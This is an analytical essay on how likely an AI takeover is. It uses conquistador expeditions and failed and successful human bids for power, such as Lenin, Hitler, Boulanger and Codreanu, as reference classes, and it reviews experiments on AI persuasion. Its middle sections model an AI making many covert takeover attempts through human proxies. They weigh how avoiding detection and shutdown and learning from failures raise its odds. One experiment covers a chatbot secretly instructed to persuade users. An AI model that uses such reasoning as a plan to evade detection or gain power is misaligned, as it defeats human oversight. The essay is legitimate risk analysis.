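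Estimating the probability of a takeover requires a different kind of evidence. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* accepts that stories are good for conveying risks but calls them "a bad way to predict the future". Most are too specific to be probable and, more importantly, they tend to have short, simple chains of causes, while real events are complex and have many. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) instead collected reference classes, which are groups of past events similar enough to an AI catastrophe to suggest a starting probability. A reference class has to include failed attempts, because one made up entirely of successful takeovers would put the chance of success at 100%.

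### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, deserves more attention because it answers the charge of picking convenient cases. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell to him and his allies two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. The argument runs as follows:

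1. Three small forces quickly conquered large regions.
2. They had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better.
3. Strategic and diplomatic cunning, which they had gained from experience, explains much of the rest.
4. An AI could have a similar advantage over people.
5. So it is less implausible than many people think that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances.

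The post contains all three kinds of claim. Kokotajlo makes a claim about possibility when he says it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world. The third step is a claim about what brought success. Near the end, he confidently predicts that AIs "should be able to conquer the world just fine" even while competing with one another.

He calls cherry-picking the "wrong answer" to why the conquests happened. He argues that it can't be a coincidence that three such conquerors came from one small region in one short period, and that dozens of less spectacular ones followed. He adds that the conquistadors' victories were not a few successes among many failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and there was no comparable ocean where the Portuguese could have tried and failed.

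The point about region and period has some force because it implicitly compares Spain and Portugal with all the places that produced no such conquerors. The comparison suggests that something about the two countries mattered, but that may have been the number of people who attempted conquest. More attempts would produce more successful conquerors even if each attempt had the same chance of success as one made from elsewhere.

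Kokotajlo acknowledges that he hadn't heard of Afonso until the morning he began writing. He wanted a third example, predicted from the first two that a similar story must exist, and went looking for one. His correct prediction is some evidence, but it was easy to get right. Suppose there were 20 other expeditions to search through. If half of all expeditions succeeded, he was almost certain to find a success. If only one in 20 succeeded, he still had a 64% chance, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. Finding Afonso therefore barely helps distinguish a high success rate from a very low one. A success in a single expedition picked at random would have favoured the higher rate by ten to one.

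### The expeditions that failed

He did not look for failures, although his own account includes one. The Spanish force that landed in 1520 under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés lost, even though it was about twice the size of Cortés's and had the same technology. There were many other failures. These are some of the better-known Spanish expeditions to the American mainland between 1519 and 1543, with approximate numbers that leave out local allies.

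| Leader and destination | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | 500 at first | Conquered the Aztec empire |
| Narváez, Mexico, 1520 | 1,000 | Lost to Cortés, who took over the survivors |
| Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | 200 | Retreated after an attack; its leader died of his wound |
| Alvarado, Guatemala, 1524 | 400 | Conquered the highlands after years of fighting |
| Pizarro, towards Peru, 1524–28 | 80, then 160 | Turned back twice |
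| Ayllón, south-eastern North America, 1526 | 600 | Gave up within months; about 150 returned |
| Montejo, Yucatán, 1527–35 | 400 at first | Withdrew twice |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | 400 | Of the 300 who marched inland, four reached Mexico |
| Pizarro, Peru, 1532–33 | 168 | Captured the emperor and took the capital |
| Mendoza, Río de la Plata, 1536 | Over 1,000 | Settlers abandoned Buenos Aires in 1541 |
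| Jiménez de Quesada, Colombia, 1536–38 | 700 or more | Conquered the Muisca with fewer than 200 survivors |
| De Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | 600 or more | Its leader died; about half returned, leaving no colony |

Ten of the fourteen expeditions failed, counting Pizarro's and Montejo's early attempts separately. The list is too incomplete to give a success rate, since it omits successes such as Nuño de Guzmán's in western Mexico, as well as little-known expeditions. But ten prominent failures are hard to reconcile with the statement that the conquistadors did not have many.

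In his reply to the cherry-picking charge, Kokotajlo also draws successes and failures from different populations. He includes dozens of lesser conquerors from the same region and period among the successes, but looks only for failed attacks on the biggest targets. If the lesser successes count, so do failures such as Ayllón's colony and Narváez's march through Florida.

Even in the Indian Ocean, the Portuguese failed several times. Defenders drove Afonso out of Calicut in January 1510, and he lost Goa within months of first taking it, then recaptured it that November. He failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513 and secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515, although according to the post he had completed the Portuguese plan by 1513. Farther east, Chinese fleets defeated Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522.

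Kokotajlo could narrow his claim to attacks on large, centralised empires. That would be a legitimate scope condition, because a target's size and organisation can be judged before anyone knows the result. Within that scope he has three successes from three targets, if the Indian Ocean counts as one. But with so few cases, a true success rate of only 37% would still produce three successes out of three about one time in twenty. The cases also weren't independent, since he suspects that Pizarro learned from Cortés.

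Narrowing the claim also weakens his explanation. He attributes the conquerors' cunning to experience, but several of the men who failed had plenty of it. Juan Ponce de León had conquered Puerto Rico, Narváez had helped to conquer Cuba, and Francisco de Montejo had sailed with Cortés. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru. In North America he had several times as many men as Pizarro, and he repeatedly seized local chiefs as hostages, much as Pizarro had seized the emperor. This got him food and porters, but no chief there ruled an empire that he could take over. Yucatán was also divided, among many Maya rulers, so capturing one of them could not give Montejo control of the peninsula, and his son needed years of further fighting in the 1540s to take most of it.

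So experience and European weapons were not sufficient, and the target seems to have mattered a great deal. Cunning may still have helped. Before Cortés attacked Narváez's camp in 1520, his agents had been winning over Narváez's men with gold, and many put up little resistance. This is good within-case evidence that diplomacy contributed to one victory, but it doesn't show that cunning separates the winners in the table from the losers. To show that, we would need to know how de Soto, Ayllón and the rest dealt with the people they met.

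Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors can't all have been exceptional commanders, because that would be too much talent for one small region. But if Spain and Portugal sent out dozens of expeditions, a few of the commanders would have been unusually able or lucky even without a surplus of talent, and they would have been the most likely to win and become famous.

### Disease and the later edits

Matthew Barnett and other readers of the post mostly raised a different objection, that smallpox and other Old World diseases had done more than technology or strategy to defeat the American empires. Kokotajlo first replied that disease had not helped Afonso. He also argued that even if disease had cut the Aztecs' and Incas' strength by 90%, the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered. His critics answered that a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, so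 its strength could fall by much more than 90%.

He accepted part of this and added a caveat limiting the post's lesson to "times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long history books on the subject, he withdrew the caveat and wrote that his original claims had been correct. Reading more about the conquests can help settle how much disease mattered in Mexico and Peru, but estimating how often such expeditions succeeded also requires reading about the ones that failed.

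One reader came close to this point by objecting that a broad survey of military campaigns would be better evidence about AI than Afonso's case. Other readers thought that horses and ocean-going ships had given the Europeans a bigger advantage than the post allowed, which would weaken the claim that a small advantage is enough. The discussion included at least one negative case, Japan, which faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s and kept its independence. It also included another success, Robert Clive's takeover of Bengal for the East India Company.

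The best defence of the post is that it was meant to refute a claim about what is necessary. In the discussion, its author explained that he was answering people who believed that an entity could take over the world only if it began with enormous power or grew much faster than everyone else for a while. A single counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, so the failed expeditions are irrelevant to it.

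Cortés is a good counterexample to part of that belief, because he began with very little and ended up leading a winning side. But according to the figures in the post, by the final assault on the Aztec capital he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so Spaniards were only about 1% of the winning army. The case shows that a small group can recruit and lead a large coalition, but not that a weak coalition can beat a strong one. It also involved only one region of the world.

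### What if an AI could try many times?

A writer who accepts that most bids for power fail can still argue that an AI would eventually succeed. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests backing a portfolio of human proxies and "doubling down" on those who make progress. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

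1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The strongest reply to the complaint about missing failures is that an AI needs to win only once, and with enough attempts even a very low success rate makes eventual success probable. But estimating that rate requires counting the failures. Lenin's success shows only that the rate was above zero for someone in his position. It could be closer to 1% or to one in a million, and at one in a million even 1,000 attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of producing a success.

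The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one neither affects the others' chances nor provides evidence about them. Attempts by the same AI at about the same time probably wouldn't be independent. For example, if every proxy relied on the same method, a defence that stopped one might stop them all. Suppose there is a 2% chance that society is so vulnerable that half of all attempts would work, and a 98% chance that none would. The average attempt then has a 1% chance of success, as in the middle row of the table. But 100 attempts would have only about a 2% chance of producing a success, rather than the 63% given by the formula, because there is a 98% chance that they would all fail.

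A failed attempt may also end the series. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of failing so conspicuously that people shut the AI down. The AI's chance of winning before that happens is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10) = 9%,

however many attempts it plans to make. Shutdown after detection is exactly what the author of *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* expects, which is why the AI in that essay is so careful. The two essays therefore describe AIs in quite different positions, and an argument that borrows from both has to explain how an AI could cast a wide net without anyone noticing.

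Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Pizarro turned back twice before he succeeded, and he had Cortés's example to study. In the talk that Brown describes, Hinton pointed out that what one copy of an AI model learns can be shared with all the others. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points. The chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would then be about 83%, compared with 40% if the attacker learned nothing.

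Opponents also learn. After rebelling against Pizarro's men in 1536, Manco Inca's forces wiped out several columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Latin American governments that defeated Castro's imitators had studied his methods, and many had American training and equipment. By the time an AI used its hundredth proxy, people would have seen the earlier ones, unless nobody had noticed what those proxies were doing.

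## Which failed bids belong beside Lenin and Hitler?

The failed bids that belong beside Lenin and Hitler are those of persuasive leaders who sought power in at least partly favourable conditions and lost, such as Georges Boulanger in France and Corneliu Codreanu in Romania. Some of them had a large following during a crisis, so persuasion was not always enough even in those conditions. Hitler in 1923 and Lenin in July 1917 also had setbacks, when they were presumably about as persuasive as when they won. It is much harder to say how much persuasion helped the winners, and the answer can change with the choice of failures.

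### Defining a bid

The comparison covers organised bids for power whose leaders gained their followers mainly by persuading them, not by paying or commanding them. When the bid begins, the leader must hold no post in the national government, command no army and lack the personal wealth to fund the movement. A bid succeeds if it wins control of a state's government and armed forces.

These rules exclude some famous winners. Bonaparte, one of the three examples in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, was already a general when he seized power in 1799, and his soldiers drove out the legislators who resisted. Cortés led an armed expedition. Lenin and Hitler qualify, although armed workers and soldiers carried out Lenin's seizure of power, and the Nazis used street violence and backroom deals as well as propaganda. Both men had won over most of their armed supporters by persuasion.

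An ordinary election can also give a persuasive outsider control of a government and its army. Abraham Lincoln held no office when he won the US presidency in 1860, and he had made his name largely through speeches. Writers who fear a takeover aren't worried about wins like his, so the population includes only leaders who wanted power beyond the usual constitutional limits, or whose opponents had good reason to think they did.

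### Which failures are relevant?

Mahoney and Goertz's two rules count a failed bid as relevant if at least one cause in the theory was present, unless something already known made success impossible. Suppose the theory is that a persuasive leader wins power with the help of a mass following, a crisis and a divided elite. Persuasiveness alone would qualify every eloquent street preacher, so it makes sense to require at least one of the other three causes. Oswald Mosley passes this test because Britain was in a crisis when he founded the British Union of Fascists in 1932, with nearly three million unemployed.

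Treating success as impossible wherever the army stayed loyal to the government would exclude most of the failures because of how they ended. An army's loyalty can also change during a bid, sometimes because the challenger has persuaded the soldiers.

The right failures also depend on the exact claim.

| Claim | Failures that count against it |
|---|---|
| Persuasion is enough to win power | Any persuasive leader who lost, even in calm times |
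| Persuasion is enough in a crisis | Persuasive leaders who lost during a crisis |
| Persuasion improves a leader's chances in a crisis | No single failure; a researcher has to compare the success rates of more and less persuasive leaders in crises |

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* comes close to the claim about crises when it says that the market for power "has not been robust to political geniuses during trying times". A brilliant speaker's failure in a calm country would not be evidence against this, so Mosley's failure is evidence against it only if the 1930s count as trying times for Britain.

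Defenders of the claim can say that Britain's crisis was too mild, although *Appendix F* warns that dropping cases as irrelevant may hide useful observations. To prevent this, a researcher should define a crisis in advance by something measurable, such as an unemployment rate or a recent defeat in war.

### Nine bids for power

The table applies the rules, fairly loosely, to nine well-known bids.

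| Bid | Following | Crisis | Armed forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenin, Russia, October 1917 | Majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets | A losing war and a weak provisional government | Most of the capital's garrison backed the Soviet or stayed out | Won, then fought a civil war |
| Mussolini, Italy, 1922 | Over 200,000 party members, many in armed squads | Political violence and short-lived governments | Did not act, because the king refused to declare martial law | Won; the king made him prime minister |
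| Hitler, Germany, 1933 | 33% of the vote in November 1932 | Mass unemployment and a deadlocked parliament | Army leaders accepted his appointment | Won; the president made him chancellor |
| Khomeini, Iran, 1979 | Millions of demonstrators | Months of strikes, including in the oil industry | Declared themselves neutral | Won |
| Boulanger, France, 1889 | 244,000 votes in Paris, against 160,000 for his main rival | A scandal over the sale of honours, which had brought down a president | He never asked them to move | Lost; he fled abroad |
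| Spartacists, Germany, January 1919 | Huge crowds in Berlin, but few people willing to fight | A lost war and the fall of the monarchy | Government troops and volunteer units crushed the rising | Lost; soldiers murdered two leaders |
| Mosley, Britain, 1932–40 | About 50,000 members at the peak | Mass unemployment, but a government with a huge majority | Stayed loyal | Lost; he never won a seat for his party |
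| Codreanu, Romania, 1937–38 | About 16% of the vote | An election that gave no party a majority | Obeyed the king | Lost; the king took power himself, and gendarmes killed Codreanu |
| Huey Long, United States, 1934–35 | Claimed over seven million members in his clubs | The Depression | Never came into play | Lost; an assassin shot him before the 1936 election |

These are famous cases, picked with their outcomes already known, so the table illustrates a method and can't give a success rate. It can still refute claims that certain conditions are enough for success. Codreanu had a devoted following and a political crisis but lost. The Spartacists also lost, even though defeat in war and a collapsing state made their crisis about as severe as any.

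Neither a crisis nor a large following separates the winners from the losers in the table. The stance of the armed forces comes closer, since they stood aside or helped in all four victories. But the outcome is defined partly as control of the armed forces, so this pattern is not very surprising. Knowing why they stood aside would be more useful. In Italy and Germany, a head of state invited the challenger into office, so very few people's support mattered most at the end. In Petrograd and Tehran, many ordinary soldiers were no longer willing to fight for the government.

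The table can't show how much persuasion helped, because it contains only leaders with a reputation for winning people over. Boulanger is a partial exception if persuasion means oratory. He was a poor speaker in parliament, and his mass following owed much to his army reforms, his defiance of Germany and a rich duchess's money.

Mikkelsen argues that failures in a carefully bounded population can show how a possible outcome didn't come about. The five losers failed in different ways. After Boulanger won his Paris seat in January 1889, many supporters expected a coup that night, but he decided to wait for the general election. That gave the government time to prosecute his allies, issue a warrant for his arrest and stop candidates from running in several districts at once. In Romania, the king set up a dictatorship before Codreanu could. Because Long was murdered, we can tell little about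 whether he would have won, and his bid may be better described as unfinished.

Historians often blame Boulanger's defeat on his indecision, but Hitler also hesitated for hours during his failed coup in 1923 and later took power.

### Hitler in 1923 and 1933

Comparing a leader's defeat with his later victory holds many personal qualities roughly constant. Hitler already had a reputation as a speaker in 1923, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Beer Hall Putsch (Munich Putsch)* puts the Nazi movement at more than 50,000 members by then. Germany was in a severe crisis, with its money almost worthless and French and Belgian troops occupying the Ruhr, its industrial heartland.

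On the evening of 8 November, Hitler interrupted a meeting in a Munich beer hall, took three leaders of the Bavarian government into another room and forced them at gunpoint to support him. They told the crowd that they were on his side. Once free, they denounced the coup and called in police and troops. The next day, Hitler led about 2,000 men into the city centre, where police stopped them in a gunfight that killed 14 Nazis and four officers.

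Mussolini's success in 1922 inspired Hitler's plan the next year to take Bavaria and then march on Berlin. Hitler copied Mussolini without having an essential advantage that Mussolini had, a head of state who preferred to give way. Louis Napoleon had made a similar mistake in 1836. His uncle Napoleon had returned from exile in 1815 and won over the soldiers sent to stop him, so Louis Napoleon expected troops in Strasbourg to join him too. The authorities quickly defeated him.

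Hitler concluded from the failed coup that he could not overthrow the republic without the army and police, and that he should use elections instead. He reorganised the party between 1925 and 1929, and it won 37% of the vote in July 1932, but its share fell to 33% in November. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, some conservative politicians who hoped to use the Nazis' popularity persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him chancellor in January 1933.

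The army's role had also changed. It had helped to defeat Hitler's coup in 1923, but by the end of 1932 it was helping to decide who governed. Weimarer Republik's *December 1932* recounts that in that month the Defence Ministry claimed it could not cope if workers and Nazi stormtroopers rose up while Poland invaded. The chronology calls this scenario unrealistic and says army leaders used it to show that they had lost confidence in the chancellor, Franz von Papen.

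Germany was in crisis both in 1923, when Hitler's putsch failed, and in 1933, when he became chancellor. The comparison suggests that a crisis and a gifted speaker were not enough in 1923. By 1933 Hitler also had a national party, a legal route to office and conservatives willing to let him into government. These advantages depended partly on his skill at persuasion, which had helped to build the party and made him worth bargaining with.

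The election of May 1928 is an imperfect third comparison, because the Nazis' poor result might reflect the bans on Hitler's public speaking as well as the better economy. The party won less than 3% of the vote. Most German states had banned Hitler from speaking in public after 1925, and Prussia, by far the largest, kept its ban until November 1928.

### Did Hitler's speeches win votes?

A more direct way to measure persuasion is to compare places that got more of it with places that got less. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) does this for Hitler's speeches. It identifies 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million.

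The Nazi party chose where Hitler spoke, so simply comparing the places he visited with those he did not would be misleading. He tended to speak in populous areas, and from 1932 he often travelled by plane, so a nearby airfield made a visit more likely. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated each county's chance of a visit from its number of voters, its earlier Nazi vote, its distance from an airfield and several other factors. They matched counties within 10 kilometres of a speech with unvisited counties that had a similar chance of a visit. They left out unvisited counties close to a speech because their residents might have attended.

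They then compared how much the vote had changed in each group since the previous election. If Nazi support rose by 15 percentage points in both the visited counties and their matches, the speeches had no measurable local effect. This method removes any fixed difference between the two groups, but it assumes that their votes would have changed by the same amount without the speeches.

Most of the estimated effects were no larger than one percentage point of all eligible voters, and few were statistically significant. In a county of average size, one point would be about 400 votes. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazis made their biggest gains, the estimated effect on their vote was negative.

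The one clear exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. The government had limited the campaign to six days, President Hindenburg did not campaign himself, and Hitler flew to 21 appearances. Hitler gained more than two million votes between the rounds but still lost. Selb and Munzert attribute some of the gain to his speeches, so persuasion may have worked best when opponents had little time or opportunity to respond.

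Many historians have inferred from the Nazi party's rise at the polls that its propaganda worked, which is the error of explaining a success by whatever preceded it. Selb and Munzert give good reason to doubt that inference, but their results don't show that Hitler's oratory was useless. They measured only what a visit added locally to the party's other efforts, so their comparison of visited and unvisited counties would miss any votes his reputation as a speaker won evenly across Germany. They consider such a nationwide effect unlikely, because the press was fragmented and the party had little access to radio. They also acknowledge that the speeches might have raised money, recruited members or made the party look energetic.

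Recruits and money could matter a lot over several years. A speech in Munich in 1922 might have brought in someone who organised a branch in Saxony in 1930, and a comparison of counties would miss this effect.

### Lenin in July and October 1917

Lenin compared two moments in his own bid before he had won. In September 1917 he sent his party's Central Committee a letter, *Marxism and Insurrection* (first published in 1921). He wanted the Bolsheviks to start an armed rising, and he argued that conditions had changed since 3–4 July, when armed demonstrators had filled Petrograd and the government had regained control.

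| | July 1917 | September 1917 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and soldiers | No Bolshevik majority in Petrograd or Moscow | Majorities in both cities' soviets |
| The country | No nationwide revolutionary upsurge | Soviets were taking power in many places |
| Opponents | Not seriously divided | Wavering over the war and over whom to govern with |
| The army and provinces | Would have marched against Petrograd | No longer the same threat |

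In between, General Lavr Kornilov had moved troops towards the capital in what looked like an attempted coup, and the Bolsheviks had helped resist him. Lenin attributed the party's new majority to the government's harsh treatment of the Bolsheviks and to Kornilov's revolt rather than to better speeches, writing that it was "created solely by the history of July and August".

Lenin had reasons to exaggerate the change. He was writing to persuade colleagues who doubted that a rising could succeed, and he had to explain why July had been too early and September was not. In *The History of the Russian Revolution*, Leon Trotsky held that most workers in the capital, and the active part of its garrison, already supported the Bolsheviks in July, although other parties still had the majority in the Soviet. If Trotsky was right, support in the capital changed less than Lenin claimed.

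Some Bolsheviks also doubted the provinces were ready. Tony Cliff, a Marxist writer, quotes one who expected the whole Petrograd garrison to come out if the Soviet called on it, but feared the rest of Russia would leave the capital isolated. Lenin had told the committee that victory was assured. The rising in Petrograd succeeded, but the Bolsheviks then had to fight a civil war to control the country.

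According to Trotsky, Lenin spent the 111 days from 6 July to 25 October in hiding, without direct contact with the masses. His own oratory therefore can't explain why Bolshevik support grew in those months, but he was still writing, and other Bolsheviks, including Trotsky, were speaking to crowds. In his letter, Lenin proposed sending party members into factories and barracks to make "ardent and impassioned speeches". He also called for occupying the telegraph and telephone exchange and arresting the government, so he regarded persuasion as one part of an insurrection.

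It is also debatable whether the July Days were a bid for power. The demonstrators wanted the soviets to take power, and the soviets' leaders refused. Bolshevik leaders hesitated, and Lenin later wrote that taking power then would have been a mistake. Hitler's 1923 coup attempt was much more clearly a bid for power.

### What the same-leader comparisons leave out

Both comparisons support the view that a persuasive leader can fail in one situation and succeed in another. They do not isolate the effect of circumstances, because the leaders also learned from their failures. Hitler changed his strategy after 1923, and the Bolsheviks could learn from the failed July 1917 rising. Hitler also began using loudspeakers and aircraft, which let him reach more people even if his skill had not improved.

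Choosing only leaders who eventually won is a more basic problem, because every comparison then ends in victory. Suppose that 100 leaders fail in a first bid and survive to make a second. Conditions improve for 40 of them, and 4 of those 40 win, while everyone else loses again. A historian who compares each winner's first and second bids will find that conditions improved every time. But conditions also improved for 36 leaders who lost, so even with better conditions, only one in ten second bids succeeded.

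A fair sample would include people who failed more than once. Louis Napoleon failed again in 1840, at Boulogne, and won the presidency only in 1848. Auguste Blanqui, a French revolutionary, took part in several risings over more than thirty years, including one that occupied Paris's city hall in October 1870. He never held power for more than a few hours. Lenin's critics accused him of "Blanquism", meaning that he relied on a small conspiracy, as Blanqui had.

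A comparison can also follow one leader from strength to defeat. In January 1889 Boulanger won easily in Paris, and many people thought he could take over the state. In that autumn's elections his movement won only 72 of 576 seats. In the eight months between, the government had changed the election rules and Boulanger had fled. He had not become a worse speaker, but his flight probably made him less persuasive because it disappointed the people who had believed in him. A leader's appeal depends partly on whether followers expect him to win, so it's hard to hold persuasiveness constant even within one person's career.

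### How the choice of population changes the verdict

Persuasive leaders in the same history can look almost certain to win or likely to lose, depending on which bids count. Reclassifying the nine bids shows how large the difference can be.

| Which bids count | Won | Lost | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Only leaders who had never held high government office, commanded troops or had a fortune | 4 | 2 | 67% |
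| All nine, with Hitler in 1923 and Lenin in July 1917 as separate failures | 4 | 7 | 36% |
| Only bids where the armed forces stood aside or helped | 4 | 0 | 100% |

None of these percentages estimates anything, since they all come from the same hand-picked list. The second row applies the starting point more strictly, which removes Boulanger, who had been a general and minister of war; Mosley, a rich baronet and former minister; and Long, a senator and former governor. All three failed, so the success rate rises. A strict rule is legitimate if it applies equally to winners, as it does when it excludes Bonaparte. The rule in the last row is not legitimate, because it selects cases by something close to the outcome.

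Including more kinds of bids in the population usually lowers the success rate. If Fidel Castro counts as a persuasive leader because he talked people into joining him, so do the Latin American guerrilla leaders who followed his example and lost. If every group with a manifesto and a speaker counts, there are thousands of failures, many of them unrecorded, and the success rate is probably close to zero.

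Whether a bid counts as failed also depends on when the study ends. Codreanu lost in 1938, but his movement, the Iron Guard, entered Romania's government in September 1940. It shared power with General Ion Antonescu, whose army crushed its revolt the following January. A study that ended in December 1940 might count the movement as at least a partial success.

The right comparison group depends on the stage at which someone asks how dangerous a movement is. A historian judging a new movement with a talented speaker should count bids from their founding, including all those that went nowhere. By the end of 1932, Germans needed to know what a party hostile to democracy would do with a third of the vote, so the relevant comparison is with other such parties that grew as large. There have been few, and they are hard to classify. The Italian Communists won 34% of the vote in 1976 and never led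 a national government, but they had already accepted parliamentary democracy by then, so they may not count as a failed bid to take over the state.

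## How far does the corrected record carry over to AI?

A good sample of human bids for power, including failures, can show what kinds of resistance a persuasive AI would probably meet, but not how often it would overcome that resistance. Experiments are better evidence about AI persuasion because researchers choose who does the persuading and record how everyone responds. In these experiments, AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in open conversations about politics, but changed few minds when it had to hide what it was doing. The results concern opinions and small donations, which are very different from control of a state.

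### Outside the human range

Suppose historians had found every bid for power since 1800 and worked out how the chance of success varied with the leader's persuasiveness. A writer worried about AI could still deny that the result applies to AI, because everyone who failed was human. They got tired, and they could talk to only so many people. An AI might be more able than any of them, run as thousands of copies and never rest. On this view, the failures of Boulanger and Codreanu are weak evidence that an AI would fail.

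If AI is so different from humans that the losers' record doesn't apply to it, then Lenin's victory doesn't help forecast what AI would do either, because the winners were human too. A writer who cites the winners but dismisses the losers as merely human is still selecting on the dependent variable.

The reply is right about forecasts, though Lenin's success can still help show that a takeover is possible. The human success rate is a minimum for AI only if AI is at least as well placed as the human challengers in every way that mattered, and it lacks some things they had. It can't hold office or stand in front of a regiment, and people may be able to switch it off. Human proxies could make up for some of this, but they would face many of the risks human challengers always have. Running many copies would allow many attempts, though that helps less if one defence stops them all.

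Even a complete human record would be hard to extrapolate. Suppose a challenger of average persuasiveness has a 1% chance of success, and the odds double with each of the first two standard deviations above average. Beyond that, the odds might keep doubling, or they might stop doubling because everyone open to persuasion has already joined.

| Persuasiveness | Chance of success if the odds keep doubling | Chance if they stop at two standard deviations |
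|---|---|---|
| Average | 1% | 1% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 5 above | 24% | 3.9% |
| 10 above | 91% | 3.9% |

Only about one person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above average on a bell curve, so history would contain few cases that could tell the two columns apart. But an AI ten standard deviations above average would nearly always win in one column and nearly always lose in the other.

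### What might still transfer

The reasons human bids failed may carry over to AI better than their failure rate does. For each failure, a historian can ask whether a more persuasive leader would have avoided it. Boulanger's hesitation was a personal weakness that an AI might not share. But the French government changed the election rules because he was winning, and Romania's king set up a dictatorship while Codreanu's movement was growing. More persuasive leaders might have provoked the same responses sooner. An AI's movement would probably provoke them too, once it was large enough for governments to notice.

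Rivals would also have AI. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* commented that seeking power over others is like a zero-sum game, so if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people might compete and power might spread out. The same reader added that the opposite could happen if a few people owned the best AI. Past contests can't settle which is more likely, because no side in them had AI to make it more persuasive.

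An AI may not face some of the obstacles that human challengers did. Human challengers usually needed soldiers to change sides or stay in their barracks. If governments hand much of their policing and military work to AI systems, an AI that controlled those systems would have fewer soldiers to persuade, and the historical record would overstate the resistance it would face.

### Testing AI against skilled persuaders

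Experiments avoid some of these difficulties by testing AI directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation that usually lasted about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A computer randomly assigned each participant to an AI, a human persuader or a control conversation about something non-political. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

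This design doesn't select on the outcome, because people were randomly assigned to the AI and the results include those who did not change their minds. About 5% dropped out before giving a final answer, too few to explain the AI's lead.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
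| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

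In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control. The AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

On this task, AI was outside the human range. The standard deviation among human persuaders of the same type was only about 0.7 points, so the AI's lead over the debaters was more than six standard deviations. But that lead was only 4.6 points of opinion. How far an AI exceeds people is a separate question from how much difference that makes, as in the invented table.

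The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how fast. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. No human orator could give every member of a crowd dozens of separate arguments, which supports the view that history is a poor guide to AI. But the advantage depends on people being willing to read so much, and the experiments did not test speech or face-to-face meetings.

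In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

### When the AI has to hide its purpose

Hackenburg and his co-authors paid people to have these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when users have not agreed to discuss a subject. They built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

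For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. The main outcome was support for basic income, measured on a three-question scale. The researchers also treated one of the questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal.

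| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on the scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Plausible range for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The hidden campaign failed mainly because the chatbot seldom brought up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in the hidden group never saw a mention, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform after five weeks, when only a third of the group had seen one. The mentions also had little effect. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

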